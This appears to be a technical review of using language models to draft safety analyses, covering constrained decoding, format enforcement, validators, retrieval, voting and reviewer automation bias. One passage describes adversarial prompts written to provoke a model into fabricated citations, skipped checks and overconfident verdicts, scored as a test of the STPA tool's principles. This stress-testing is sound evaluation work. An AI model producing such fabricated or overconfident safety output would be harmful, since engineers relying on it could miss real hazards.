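| Darif and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | Same template with no examples and with 8 | Pattern choice: 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.75 to 0.89 | Slot filling: 0.56 to 0.67 and 0.44 to 0.78, partly from matching the reference wording; no clear gain in splitting | Yes |
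| Lynch and colleagues, Llama 3 | No examples, 5 and 15 from similar equipment | Not measured separately | F1 for component lists: 0.171 to 0.587 | Yes |
| Dąbrowski and colleagues, specifications | Five kinds of prompt on five small models | Structure up one point out of 5 in three models | No change in fidelity in any model; completeness up one point in one model | Yes |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Output with 5 or 7 examples against reference sentences | Larger models followed the grammar with or without examples | Most engine requirements matched exactly; effect of examples not isolated | Partly, for larger models |
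| Roßkothen and colleagues, Qwen3-235B | Few-shot output against human versions | Not isolated | At most small corrections needed in 70 of 103 cases, against 71 for people; effect of examples not isolated | No |
| Fulford and colleagues | Expert review of one combined prompt | Not isolated | Not isolated | None described |
| Nouri and colleagues | Two versions of a HARA tool | Not isolated | Not isolated | No |

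## Forcing the format during generation

A few-shot output template only makes the right format likely, whereas constrained decoding enforces it by blocking every token that would break it. The model still chooses among the permitted values, so it can give a wrong rating in the right format.

### From schema to permitted tokens

An engineer first writes the output template as a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields, their types and their permitted values. Software converts the schema into a formal grammar, a set of rules for building valid answers. As *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains, a parser then follows the answer as it grows and rules out tokens that can only lead to an invalid result. Each new token takes four steps:

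1. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid answer.
3. The software sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. This is called masking.
4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.

If token *i* had probability *p*ᵢ before masking, a permitted token ends up with

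*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ / (sum of *p* over all permitted tokens)

Suppose a model is about to rate controllability, the schema permits only C0 to C3, and each rating is a single token. The right rating is C2:

| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| C2 (right) | 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67 |
| C1 (wrong but permitted) | 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.9 ≈ 0.33 |
| "medium" (malformed) | 0.1 | 0 |

Masking makes both ratings more likely, but C2 is still twice as likely as C1. Before masking, one run in ten produced an error that an import program would catch. With masking, every run passes the import, and a third have the wrong rating. Rerunning the prompt after each malformed answer would give the same 0.67 and 0.33, so masking here saves the retries but doesn't make the model better at choosing between the ratings. If C1 were the right rating, masking would raise the probability of the wrong one to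 0.67.

### When masking cannot hurt a correct answer

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking never makes a correct answer less likely under certain conditions. For an answer of *T* tokens,

probability with masking = probability without masking / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*_T)

Here *Z*ₜ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step *t*, given that the model has written the correct answer up to that point. No *Z* can exceed 1, so the division can't make the result smaller. In the rating example there is one step, with *Z* = 0.9. The conditions are:

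- The prompt is the same with and without masking.
- Any reasoning the model writes before the answer is the same.
- The prompt asks for the format that the schema enforces, and the scoring accepts only that format.
- The schema permits the correct answer.

A carelessly written schema can easily break the last condition. If the severity list starts at S1 and has no "unknown", the model cannot rate a harmless event S0 or mark an unclear one as unknown. The second condition fails when the mask also covers the reasoning, because the mask may then change its content. Nguyen and colleagues say this effect can be positive or negative.

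The proof also compares masking with a single unmasked attempt, which is a lower bar than retrying until the answer is valid. Masking and retrying can give very different results for answers longer than one token, because the mask checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an extreme case with 17 valid strings that are equally likely under the model. Only one of them, 00000, starts with 0. The model writes 0 first in half of attempts, and the mask then forces the rest, so half the outputs are 00000 instead of one in 17.

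The same thing could happen with component names. In this invented example, the schema permits two names, but the model prefers a third that the car does not have:

| Component | No mask | Mask | Retry until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake pressure sensor (not permitted) | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake control module | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Wheel speed sensor | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

The mask allows "brake" because one valid name starts with it, and after that only "control module" fits. If the wheel speed sensor is the right answer, masking has not made it less likely, as the proof shows. But retrying would have made it almost three times as likely, though it would have taken about three attempts per answer. The masked answer also hides that the model was likely to name a part that does not exist, which would be useful for a reviewer to know.

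### The dispute over format and reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether strict formats make models reason worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, started much of the debate. They tested five main models on reasoning tasks, such as maths word problems and joining the last letters of several names, and on classification tasks, such as choosing one of 49 diseases. They compared free text, a prompt that asked for JSON, and "JSON mode", a setting that enforces valid JSON but not a particular schema. Some of the accuracy figures were:

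| Task | Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 49.3% | 29.9% |
| Maths | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.2% | 47.8% |
| Maths | Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 48.9% | 65.4% |
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7% | 25.2% | 1.8% |
| Diagnosis | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6% | 60.3% | 84.9% |

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning but can help classification, where they narrow the choice of answers. They also found a simpler explanation for their worst result. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in the last-letter task, so it answered before reasoning. When they later tested GPT-4o-mini, the gaps between a fully enforced schema and free text were small. The model scored 91.7% with the schema and 94.6% with free text in maths, and 86.1% and 83.1% respectively in the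 last-letter task.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the reported gap to differences in prompts and output formats. They ran ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on similar tasks, using an eleventh only to extract answers, and kept the prompt fixed while they turned enforcement on and off. They did this for three ways of combining reasoning with JSON. Each cell shows accuracy without and then with enforcement, which included limits on the answer's value:

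| Task | Model | Reasoning field inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON in one pass | Free reasoning, then a second model call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Llama 3 8B | 42.1 → 71.8% | 74.7 → 77.8% | 76.4 → 77.1% |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2 → 91.9% | 90.4 → 93.9% | 91.1 → 92.6% |
| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 0 → 2.0% | 53.6 → 71.0% | 68.7 → 71.3% |
| Last letters | Qwen3-8B | 75.6 → 79.6% | 72.0 → 76.4% | 72.1 → 73.5% |
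| Last letters | Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 → 88.9% | 87.6 → 92.8% | 89.6 → 91.6% |

Enforcement raised every score in the table, so switching it off would not have helped Llama 3 8B. Even with enforcement, the model got only 2.0% of the last-letter questions right when it reasoned inside the JSON, compared with 71.0% when it reasoned first, outside the JSON. Tam and colleagues were therefore right that a format can badly damage reasoning.

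Some of the gains from enforcement are less impressive than they look, because the scoring counted JSON inside a code fence as unreadable and therefore wrong. With the reasoning field, enforcement raised Gemma 2 9B's maths score from 0% to 86.7%, but only 0.2% of its unenforced answers were readable. A few lines of code to remove the fences might have made many of the others readable.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, avoided much of this problem by also extracting answers from malformed output. They tested six open models on three reasoning tasks in four formats, and the format significantly changed accuracy in 39 of the 72 combinations. In 36 of those 39, asking for the format in the prompt was enough to cause the change. Average accuracy was 61.5% for free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Adding few-shot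 examples or a schema description to the prompt did not recover most of the loss.

Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. However, GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy fell by 59 percentage points when software enforced XML, another labelled text format, compared with under 3 points when the prompt only requested it. The model often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect its structured-output training covered mainly JSON. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites another study that found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

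One result appears to conflict with the proof. In *The Constraint Tax*, Jaideep Ray had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid JSON with or without enforcement, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when software enforced the schema. Almost all the errors were in the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A mask that permits everything a model was going to write cannot change its answer, so either the enforcement blocked something harmless, such as the model's usual spacing, or the two set-ups differed in some other way. This is a reason to test the actual software a project will use, since the proof covers the mathematics of masking and not every implementation of it.

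Neither Tam and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested safety engineering. Rating controllability resembles classification because the answer comes from a short list, but it also takes reasoning about speed, distance and the driver. A project therefore can't determine from their results whether enforcement would help or harm its ratings.

### Where to put the reasoning

The simplest remedy is to put a reasoning field before the answer field. In a smaller test by Ray, four small models got 26.8% of answers right when the schema had only an answer field and 36.5% when it also had a field for a short rationale.

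A second option is to let the model answer freely and then convert the answer into the template in a second call. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of their 72 combinations and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think privately before a formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 but worsened it in 11. The extra call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes a free draft and then a constrained answer based on it. On maths questions, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 49.4% to 73.9% for one with 1.5 billion.

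The second call can introduce new errors, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B. In a hazard table, it might shorten "on a wet downhill road" to "on a road" and remove the reason for the rating. Keeping the free draft next to the finished row lets a reviewer check for such losses.

*Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes how to do both steps in one pass. The model reasons freely until it is about to end its answer, and the software then switches on the mask to make it write the JSON. Waiting until then keeps the software from cutting off the reasoning, and the method adds only 5 to 20 tokens. In the table above, it had the highest enforced score in three of the five rows, but Qwen3-8B did best with a reasoning field inside the JSON.

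Engineers should first check whether written reasoning helps. In the SAFARI tests, asking for it lowered all nine models' scores for severity and controllability. No arrangement of fields will fix reasoning that leads to the wrong rating. Dictating how the reasoning starts is also unreliable. When Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step" on competition maths, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.3% for Qwen3.5-27B but fell from 62.2% to 55.6% for Qwen3.5-4B.

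### Limits on permitted values

Nguyen and colleagues got their most consistent gains, up to 17.4 percentage points, from limiting the answer's value as well as its format. In the last-letter task, for example, the schema required exactly four letters. One model correctly worked out the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". With the limit in place, it wrote "oyaa".

This worked because the schema specified the length of the right answer. A list of ratings from C0 to C3 doesn't indicate which rating is right, so it can block "medium" but not a wrong C1. Limits are more useful for names and links. If software builds the list of permitted hazard labels from the project's own hazard table, a requirement cannot refer to a nonexistent hazard H-7, though it can still refer to the wrong existing hazard.

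The permitted values should also match the prompt. In a small test on film reviews, Nguyen and colleagues asked for "Positive" or "Negative" but permitted only substitutes such as "Good" and "Bad". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. A similar loss could occur if a prompt asks for "high" but the schema permits only S3.

### What commercial interfaces guarantee

*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, OpenAI's 2024 announcement of schema enforcement, reports that a new GPT-4o model followed complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests, compared with less than 40% for an older GPT-4 model. The new model also had extra training on schemas, so masking does not account for the whole difference.

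OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now all offer enforcement, but their rules differ. The table draws on OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, Google's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of values | Enforced | Enforced, except for capitalization | Supported |
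| Minimum and maximum numbers | Enforced, except on models that customers have trained further | Not enforced during generation | Supported |
| Order of fields | As in the schema | Required fields first, then optional ones | As in the schema, from Gemini 2.5 on |

Enforcing a schema can change the field order a template intended. If a schema for Claude lists an optional "reason" before a required "C", the model will write the rating first. Making both fields required prevents this. Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Anthropic's interface cannot combine enforced JSON with its built-in source citations, which matters if each row must be traced to a document.

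Both OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions for refusals and for answers that reach the token limit, so an import program has to check why the model stopped before it accepts the result. A confused model can also get stuck printing technically valid output in a loop, a rare but expensive failure that an OpenAI employee explains in Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*.

Enforcement can also slow the model down, depending on the software. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, constrained set-ups took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain prompt on maths questions, whereas Ray's calendar entries took 1.69 seconds with enforcement and 1.63 without.

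No provider guarantees that the values are true. According to OpenAI's documentation, structured outputs can still contain mistakes, and a model may hallucinate to fill a schema that does not suit the input. OpenAI also lets a schema set a minimum list length. If an engineer uses this to require at least ten hazards, any completed answer will contain at least ten rows, even if the system description supports only six.

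## Written rules, retrieved documents and automatic checks

Templates and schemas fix the form of an answer, so teams add other controls to deal with its content. They write rules into the prompt, run checking programs (validators) on the output, retrieve documents for the model to use, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Each control can reach only some of the errors:

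| Error | Rules and validators | Retrieval | Repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented component | Can compare names with a parts list | Can supply the real names | Can outvote an occasional invention |
| Invented or misapplied standard clause | Can flag a standard that is not on a list | Can supply the clause | Can outvote an occasional invention |
| Wrong causal link | Out of reach | Helps if a document states the link | Helps if most answers are right |
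| Wrong rating | Can recalculate the level, but not S, E or C | Can supply traffic or accident data | Helps if most answers are right |
| Untestable requirement | Can flag vague words | Can supply a missing figure | Little help |
| Omission | Can flag an empty slot | Can supply documented components | Merging answers adds items, voting can remove them |

Asking for written reasoning is another common addition, but Wu and colleagues found little benefit from it outside estimates of time.

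### Principles, validators and a blocked export

Tetteh and colleagues combined several of these controls in their STPA tool, which creates a slot for every command and every type of unsafe control action. Its prompt also contains 21 principles, including giving confidence and evidence for each item, writing requirements with a measurable condition and a responsible controller, and listing what the analysis may have missed.

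Eight further principles, such as recording the model version and settings, govern the software around the model. The researchers derived them by running STPA on the tool itself. One unsafe control action they found was emailing a report that still contains errors.

When the model has finished, eight validators check the analysis. The paper's two lists of validators differ, but six checks appear in both. The examples in the last column are invented:

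| Check | What it can catch | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Vague language | "Adequate", "timely" | "Within 2 seconds", when nobody specified a time |
| Active voice | "Pressure should be reduced" | A duty given to the wrong controller |
| Cited standards | A standard that does not exist | A real standard cited for something it does not require |
| Confidence | An item with no confidence level | "High" next to a false reason |
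| Overconfidence | "Certification-ready" | A modestly worded mistake |
| Limitations | No list of limitations | A list that omits the one that matters |

If a validator reports an error, the tool will not create a PDF or email the report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block. It always saves the working files, so the engineer can read and repair a faulty analysis. A person must still approve the report when the validator finds no errors.

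The earlier false requirement for the water heater, to provide the enable signal when the water is below the setpoint, could pass all six checks if the model invented a time limit, gave a false reason and stated high confidence. A filled slot shows that the model produced an entry for that command and type, but not that the entry is true.

Slots can also hide a technical failure. When DeepSeek-V3 returned cut-off answers for eight slots, the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The failures can be traced in the log, but the tool writes no requirement for a slot with that value, so eight possible dangers went unexamined. A separate value such as "failed" would mark them as still unexamined.

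### Specific rules against general ones

To test the principles, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 adversarial prompts meant to provoke faults such as made-up citations, skipped types of unsafe control action and overconfident verdicts. They ran each prompt three times under five sets of principles and scored the 300 answers as 0 (unsafe), 1 (partly safe) or 2 (safe):

| Principles in the prompt | Mean score |
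|---|---|
| None | 1.03 |
| Generic principles that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 | 1.05 |
| The 21 principles for STPA | 1.85 |

The share of fully safe results rose from 10% to 80% with the 21 principles. Adding the generic principles or the eight governance principles made no significant difference. The governance principles concern logging and export, which single answers do not involve.

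The gain is large, but the test mostly measures whether the model obeys its instructions. Completeness, consistency, confidentiality and collaboration are both categories of test prompt and headings in the list of principles. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring reflects their own view of what is safe and that no practising safety engineer scored the answers. They don't name the model they tested or say who or what scored its answers. The result is still a good reason to write rules that name a particular fault instead of telling the model to be careful and honest.

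A specific rule can itself cause errors. One principle gives a warning "within 200ms" as an example of a measurable condition, which could lead a model to supply a figure that nobody has calculated. When Claude Opus 4.8 used the tool to analyse the tool itself, all 156 requirements contained a measurable condition, but 38 cited no source. Tetteh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model left citations out rather than inventing them, but they do not report whether the conditions were justified. The model also marked none of the 156 slots "not applicable", so either every command was dangerous in all four ways or the slots led the model to find a danger in each.

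### Stable counts and a result that disappeared

Five models used the tool to analyse an emergency brake, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for unmanned aircraft. GPT-4o averaged 45 entries per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183. The paper's counts for single runs are all multiples of four, which fits four slots per command. The gap therefore seems to come from how many commands each model listed, about 11 for GPT-4o and 46 for Claude Sonnet 4. Nobody checked whether GPT-4o had missed real commands or Claude Sonnet 4 had listed unnecessary ones.

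Repeating the analyses gave similar counts. Tetteh and colleagues ran four of the models three times on each system, at temperature zero and with a different random seed each time. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and system, the standard deviation of the count was at most 12% of the mean.

In the tool's analysis of itself, adding all 29 principles to the prompt reduced this variation in the number of rows from 18% to 2%. But Fleiss' kappa, used here to measure whether the same principles appeared in the text of every run, fell from 0.75 to 0.54, so the content became less stable by this measure. Both results are rough because there were only three runs.

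One early finding failed to replicate. A program searched the tool's analysis of itself for keywords linked to the eight governance principles. In an exploratory run, the analysis covered all eight only when the prompt contained the fullest set of principles, which suggested that more principles led the model to identify more of the tool's weaknesses. When the researchers repeated the test with a fixed seed and a temperature of zero, the analysis covered six principles with none in the prompt and three with the full set. Over three repeats, the averages were 4.7 with none and 3.0 with the full set, and the researchers attribute most of the variation to noise.

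The keyword count also depended on the length of the input. Expanding the tool's description from 227 to 490 words, without adding any components, raised the count from three to eight. Anyone comparing prompts by keyword count should therefore keep the system description fixed and run each prompt several times.

### Retrieving the right specification

Retrieval suits invented names and links best, because a document often contains the correct ones. Hammad, Moro and Taher (2026), in *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis*, describe a system that drafts FMEA tables from the specifications of AUTOSAR, a standard software platform for car electronics. A fault in one software module can spread to another that depends on it, so they tested whether the system could identify such dependencies. The test covered 15 modules with 95 documented dependencies:

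| Set-up | Correct | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 33 | 89 | 62 |
| Five passages found by similarity of meaning | 41 | 0 | 54 |
| Passages for the exact module, then a check of the evidence | 95 | 0 | 0 |

When the model had no documents, 73% of the dependencies it listed were false. Similarity search removed the false dependencies but missed more than half of the real ones, because it often fetched the specification of a module with a similar name. The full system retrieves only passages labelled with the exact module, then searches them for evidence of the dependency, such as a function name or a statement that one module calls the other. In exploratory tests, this check blocked 12 of 47 analyses for lack of evidence.

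The reference list came largely from the same specifications, so the perfect score shows that the system can find what the documents state. Two of the dependencies also needed hand-written rules. A dependency is only the starting point for an FMEA row, which must also describe a failure and its effect, and Hammad and colleagues did not measure whether the rows were right. Three safety engineers who read some drafts during their normal work found them useful, but they thought some severity scores were too high and noticed that links through shared memory and interrupts were missing.

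Hammad and colleagues defend the strict check by arguing that a false dependency is worse than a missed one. That is doubtful for a safety analysis, because an engineer can look up a false dependency and delete it, while a missed one can leave a path for faults that nobody examines.

### Relevant text and better requirements

More relevant documents do not always produce measurably better requirements. In *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG*, Balu, Geissler and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to write a safety requirement for each of 58 known weaknesses in Apollo, an open self-driving system. They compared no retrieval, ordinary retrieval, and a version in which software agents chose among the documents and summarised them. GPT-3.5 also judged the results.

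The agents' summaries scored much higher for relevance than ordinary retrieved passages, but the final requirements were about equally similar to the experts' requirements in all three set-ups. The agents' high scores should also be read with caution because, in the published example, the "retrieved" summary was already a finished requirement, word for word the same as the final answer. The check that the answer agreed with its source therefore compared two identical texts.

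In the example, a camera works poorly in the rain. Without retrieval, the model wrote that the system shall not detect obstacles inaccurately or late. With ordinary retrieval, it added that the system shall switch on another sensor, and the agents' version named radar or lidar. An engineer would probably find the last version most useful, yet the judge gave it 4.5 out of 5, the same as the first. Balu and colleagues conclude that similarity scores can miss such details, but no expert reviewed the answers. Apollo's documents can confirm that the car has lidar, but engineers would need a test to find out whether it works well enough in that rain.

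The type of document matters too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ARGOS*, generated safety requirements for household robots and had Gemini 3 Pro score them out of 10:

| Added to the prompt | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 7.38 |
| Retrieved text from safety standards | 7.28 |
| Physical facts about the people, objects and tasks | 7.85 |
| Both | 7.97 |

The physical facts came from a list that experts had prepared. In one case, a robot had to handle a rose near a balloon. Without the facts, the model limited the robot's speed, which would not stop a thorn from bursting the balloon. Given the fact that roses have thorns, it limited the force of the robot's arm. A standard describes what a requirement must achieve, but it does not contain physical facts about a particular kitchen.

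The differences in the table are small compared with the spread of the scores, and people did not score the requirements. Three human reviewers did score the hazard scenarios from an earlier step, and they gave the ARGOS scenarios about 1.5 points less than the AI judge did. They also disagreed with the judge about which of the two simpler methods was better at finding rare risks. The judge preferred step-by-step scenarios that the reviewers criticised as repetitive.

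Retrieval cannot show whether a document applies to the version under analysis, or whether a hazard the document does not mention is impossible. In the avionics tests, adding retrieved text to examples did not reliably improve the results.

### Merging answers, then voting

When a model is asked several times, merging its answers reduces omissions and voting on them removes mistakes. Chen and Fleming (2026), in *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document*, do both in a method called EVE (extraction, validation and enumeration). They tested it on a new STPA dataset built from 100 patents.

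Four models first had to find the components that an STPA would need, such as sensors and actuators. Each model answered up to four differently worded prompts, every one of which asked for the complete list, and software merged the answers. The model then answered up to four validation questions about each candidate, which stayed on the list if it received at least half the votes. Averaged over the four models, the scores were:

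| Step | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One query | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| Two queries, merged | 87.8% | 33.1% |
| Four queries, merged | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| Four queries, merged, then four votes per item | 81.4% | 73.8% |

The final result is clearly better than a single query on both recall and precision. But the 92% recall and 74% precision that Chen and Fleming highlight come from different steps, and the voting removed real components as well as wrong items. Duplicates, such as "front radar" and "obstacle detection sensor" for the same part, caused much of the low precision. They report that plainly wrong items were rare. They do not explain how they prepared the reference answers.

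Their theory assumes that the queries are independent. If each query misses a component with probability 0.344, independently of the others, four queries all miss it with probability 0.344⁴ ≈ 0.014. The measured recall falls short of that:

| Merged queries | Recall if independent | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 95.9% | 90.7% |
| 4 | 98.6% | 92.1% |

After four queries, the models still missed nearly six times as many components as they would have if the misses were independent between queries. Some components are probably hard to find however the prompt is worded, so each further query finds fewer new components.

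In the last step, code combines the components with four types of fault. For *S* sensors, *C* controllers and *A* actuators, the number of entries is

4 × (*A* + *CA* + *SCA*)

Three sensors, one controller and three actuators give 4 × (3 + 3 + 9) = 60 entries. This raised the average output from 4 entries per patent to 111. As with the slots, mistakes in the component list carry through to the output. In this example, one invented sensor adds 12 entries and one missed sensor removes 12.

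Chen and Fleming scored the components but did not assess whether these 111 entries were true. Their "unsafe control actions" can also start with a faulty sensor or actuator, whereas the *STPA Handbook* uses the term only for a controller's commands. Their count is therefore not comparable with counts from a standard STPA.

### When the votes share an error

Voting works well if the errors are independent. Suppose five votes on a yes-or-no question are each wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong when three, four or five votes are wrong:

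10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

That is about 6%, less than a third of the error rate of a single vote. The benefit shrinks if the votes tend to fail together:

| How the errors occur | One vote wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 20% | 6% |
| All five wrong together in 10% of cases, otherwise independent | 20% | 11% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% |

Voting can also increase the error rate, because it reinforces whichever answer the model gives most often. If the model that writes C2 in 73% of runs should have written C3, the majority of five independent runs is wrong 87% of the time.

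A model often repeats the same error when asked the same question again. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed tests in which students asked models hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of attempts, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but about as accurate.

The students wrote their own prompts, so the wording varied, but on 28% of the questions GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tested the question, usually two or three people. GPT-4.1 is an older model, but a smaller check on three newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7, also showed high agreement on wrong answers.

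Using different models helps less than it might seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

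This also makes the common practice of having one model check another's work less reliable. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

The choice of models still matters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong. Across four pairs of models, this rate ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A project can measure the rate on its own cases with known answers before it relies on a vote.

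### Matching hazards across models

Votes on a rating are easy to count, but hazards come in different words. Tetteh and colleagues first compared items by their identifiers, which produced 100% disagreement when models used different names for the same controller. The tool now removes common words and compares the rest with the Jaccard index. It treats two items as the same if the index is above 0.4. As a cross-check, the researchers also compared numerical representations of meaning:

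| Item | Matched by words | Matched by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 25.7% | 86.8% |
| Hazards | 19.6% | 70.7% |
| Controllers | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| Unsafe control actions | 22.2% | 75.2% |
| Requirements | 15.7% | 58.4% |

The same output can therefore show 20% or 71% agreement on hazards, depending on the method. The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate, because both methods can pair opposite statements, as with the HAZOP scenarios. For example, "The controller applies the brakes when the road is clear" and the same sentence with "releases" instead of "applies" have a word-based index of 0.67, so the software would count them as agreeing.

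Majority voting is also risky for a list of hazards, because it deletes a real hazard that only one model in five has found. The tool instead reports disagreements to the engineer, who can check an unusual hazard from a single model against the system.

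## Human review and the demands of safety standards

People still have to find the wrong ratings and missing hazards that templates, schemas and checking programs don't catch. Safety standards generally require less evidence that a tool is reliable if someone is likely to catch its mistakes. How likely reviewers are to do so depends partly on when they see the model's draft and how much time they have to look for what it left out.

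### Reviewing a finished table

A structured analysis gives the reviewer small items to check, such as a task, a rating or a source. Hildebrandt argues that these are easier to review than paragraphs, but warns that a table can create false confidence if every field is filled in but the evidence is weak.

Suppose a model drafts a 20-row hazard table for a car's brakes and leaves out the hazard of rolling the wrong way on a hill. An engineer spends three minutes on each row and corrects two ratings. The record of this one-hour review looks thorough, but the engineer considered only the hazards in the table and so missed the one the model left out.

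Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that it can persist even when people have contradictory information. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a paper on nuclear safety reviews, describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a reviewer overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it, as with the hill. In an error of commission, a reviewer accepts a wrong answer despite evidence against it, such as a C1 rating for an event that test drivers could not control.

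### Experiments with doctors and pilots

Most of the experiments that Stein reviews come from medicine and aviation. In a randomized study across 13 US states, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI model. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also explained its answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without any help, and the small improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. A "reason" field in a hazard table therefore may not protect reviewers from a wrong rating.

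Other studies found similar effects:

| People | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital residents reading heart traces | The software gave deliberately wrong readings | Accuracy fell from 57% to 48% |
| Clinicians using decision software | They answered before and after seeing its advice | In 6–11% of cases they changed a right answer to a wrong one |
| Pilots in a simulator | A false alert told them to shut down an engine | Pilots who had said they would not comply did so |
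| Doctors assessing chest pain | GPT-4 assisted them | Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for one patient group and from 63% to 80% for another |

AI help can therefore improve average results and still cause errors that people would not have made alone. Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond the AI's ability.

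Engineers usually review hazard analyses in groups, but adding reviewers may not solve the problem. In one experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. People made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable for the result, but requiring them to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. Exposing people to deliberate automation failures during training also helps more than warning them, though it doesn't remove the bias.

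Neither Stein nor Siddique cites a controlled experiment on automation bias in safety engineers, and Siddique calls for such studies. Fraunhofer IKS offers some related evidence from a small manufacturing case in which engineers worked with a model through fixed checkpoints. Their hazard list was better than one from an ordinary language model and took less expert effort than a workshop, but it was less complete than one from experts alone. The published summary does not show whether the engineers would have found the missing hazards without the model's suggestions.

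Safety engineers also have more time than a pilot responding to an engine alarm. Stein expects this to reduce hasty decisions but to create problems that develop more slowly. Reviewers may stop checking a tool that is usually right, lose the skill to do the analysis themselves, or assume that a colleague has checked it.

### A model of four ways to work

Siddique's paper turns these concerns into a mathematical model. It describes four mechanisms that can weaken a reviewer who starts from an AI draft, and gives each a factor between 0 and 1:

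| Mechanism | Assumed factor |
|---|---|
| The draft's categories narrow what the reviewer thinks of | 0.8 |
| Checking the listed hazards leaves less effort for finding others | 0.3 |
| The reviewer doubts and drops some hazards that the AI did not list | 0.7 |
| Managers shorten the review because the draft arrived quickly | 0.6 |

The 0.3 comes from Siddique's estimate that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort on verification. Nobody has measured any of these factors in safety engineering, and Siddique presents them as illustrative.

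Suppose the AI finds 65% of the real hazards and an engineer working alone finds 85%. The first three factors multiply to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. If the engineer reviews the AI's draft, the expected share of hazards found is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The engineer's review of the draft raises the share of hazards found by only three percentage points, leaving it 17 points below what the engineer would have found alone. The paper states that the AI would have to find at least 74% of the hazards for this arrangement to match the engineer working alone, but its own formula gives about 84%.

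Siddique compares this arrangement with three others:

| Arrangement | Expected share of hazards found |
|---|---|
| The AI drafts and one engineer reviews | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst merges the results | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis and the AI only formats it and checks references | 84% |
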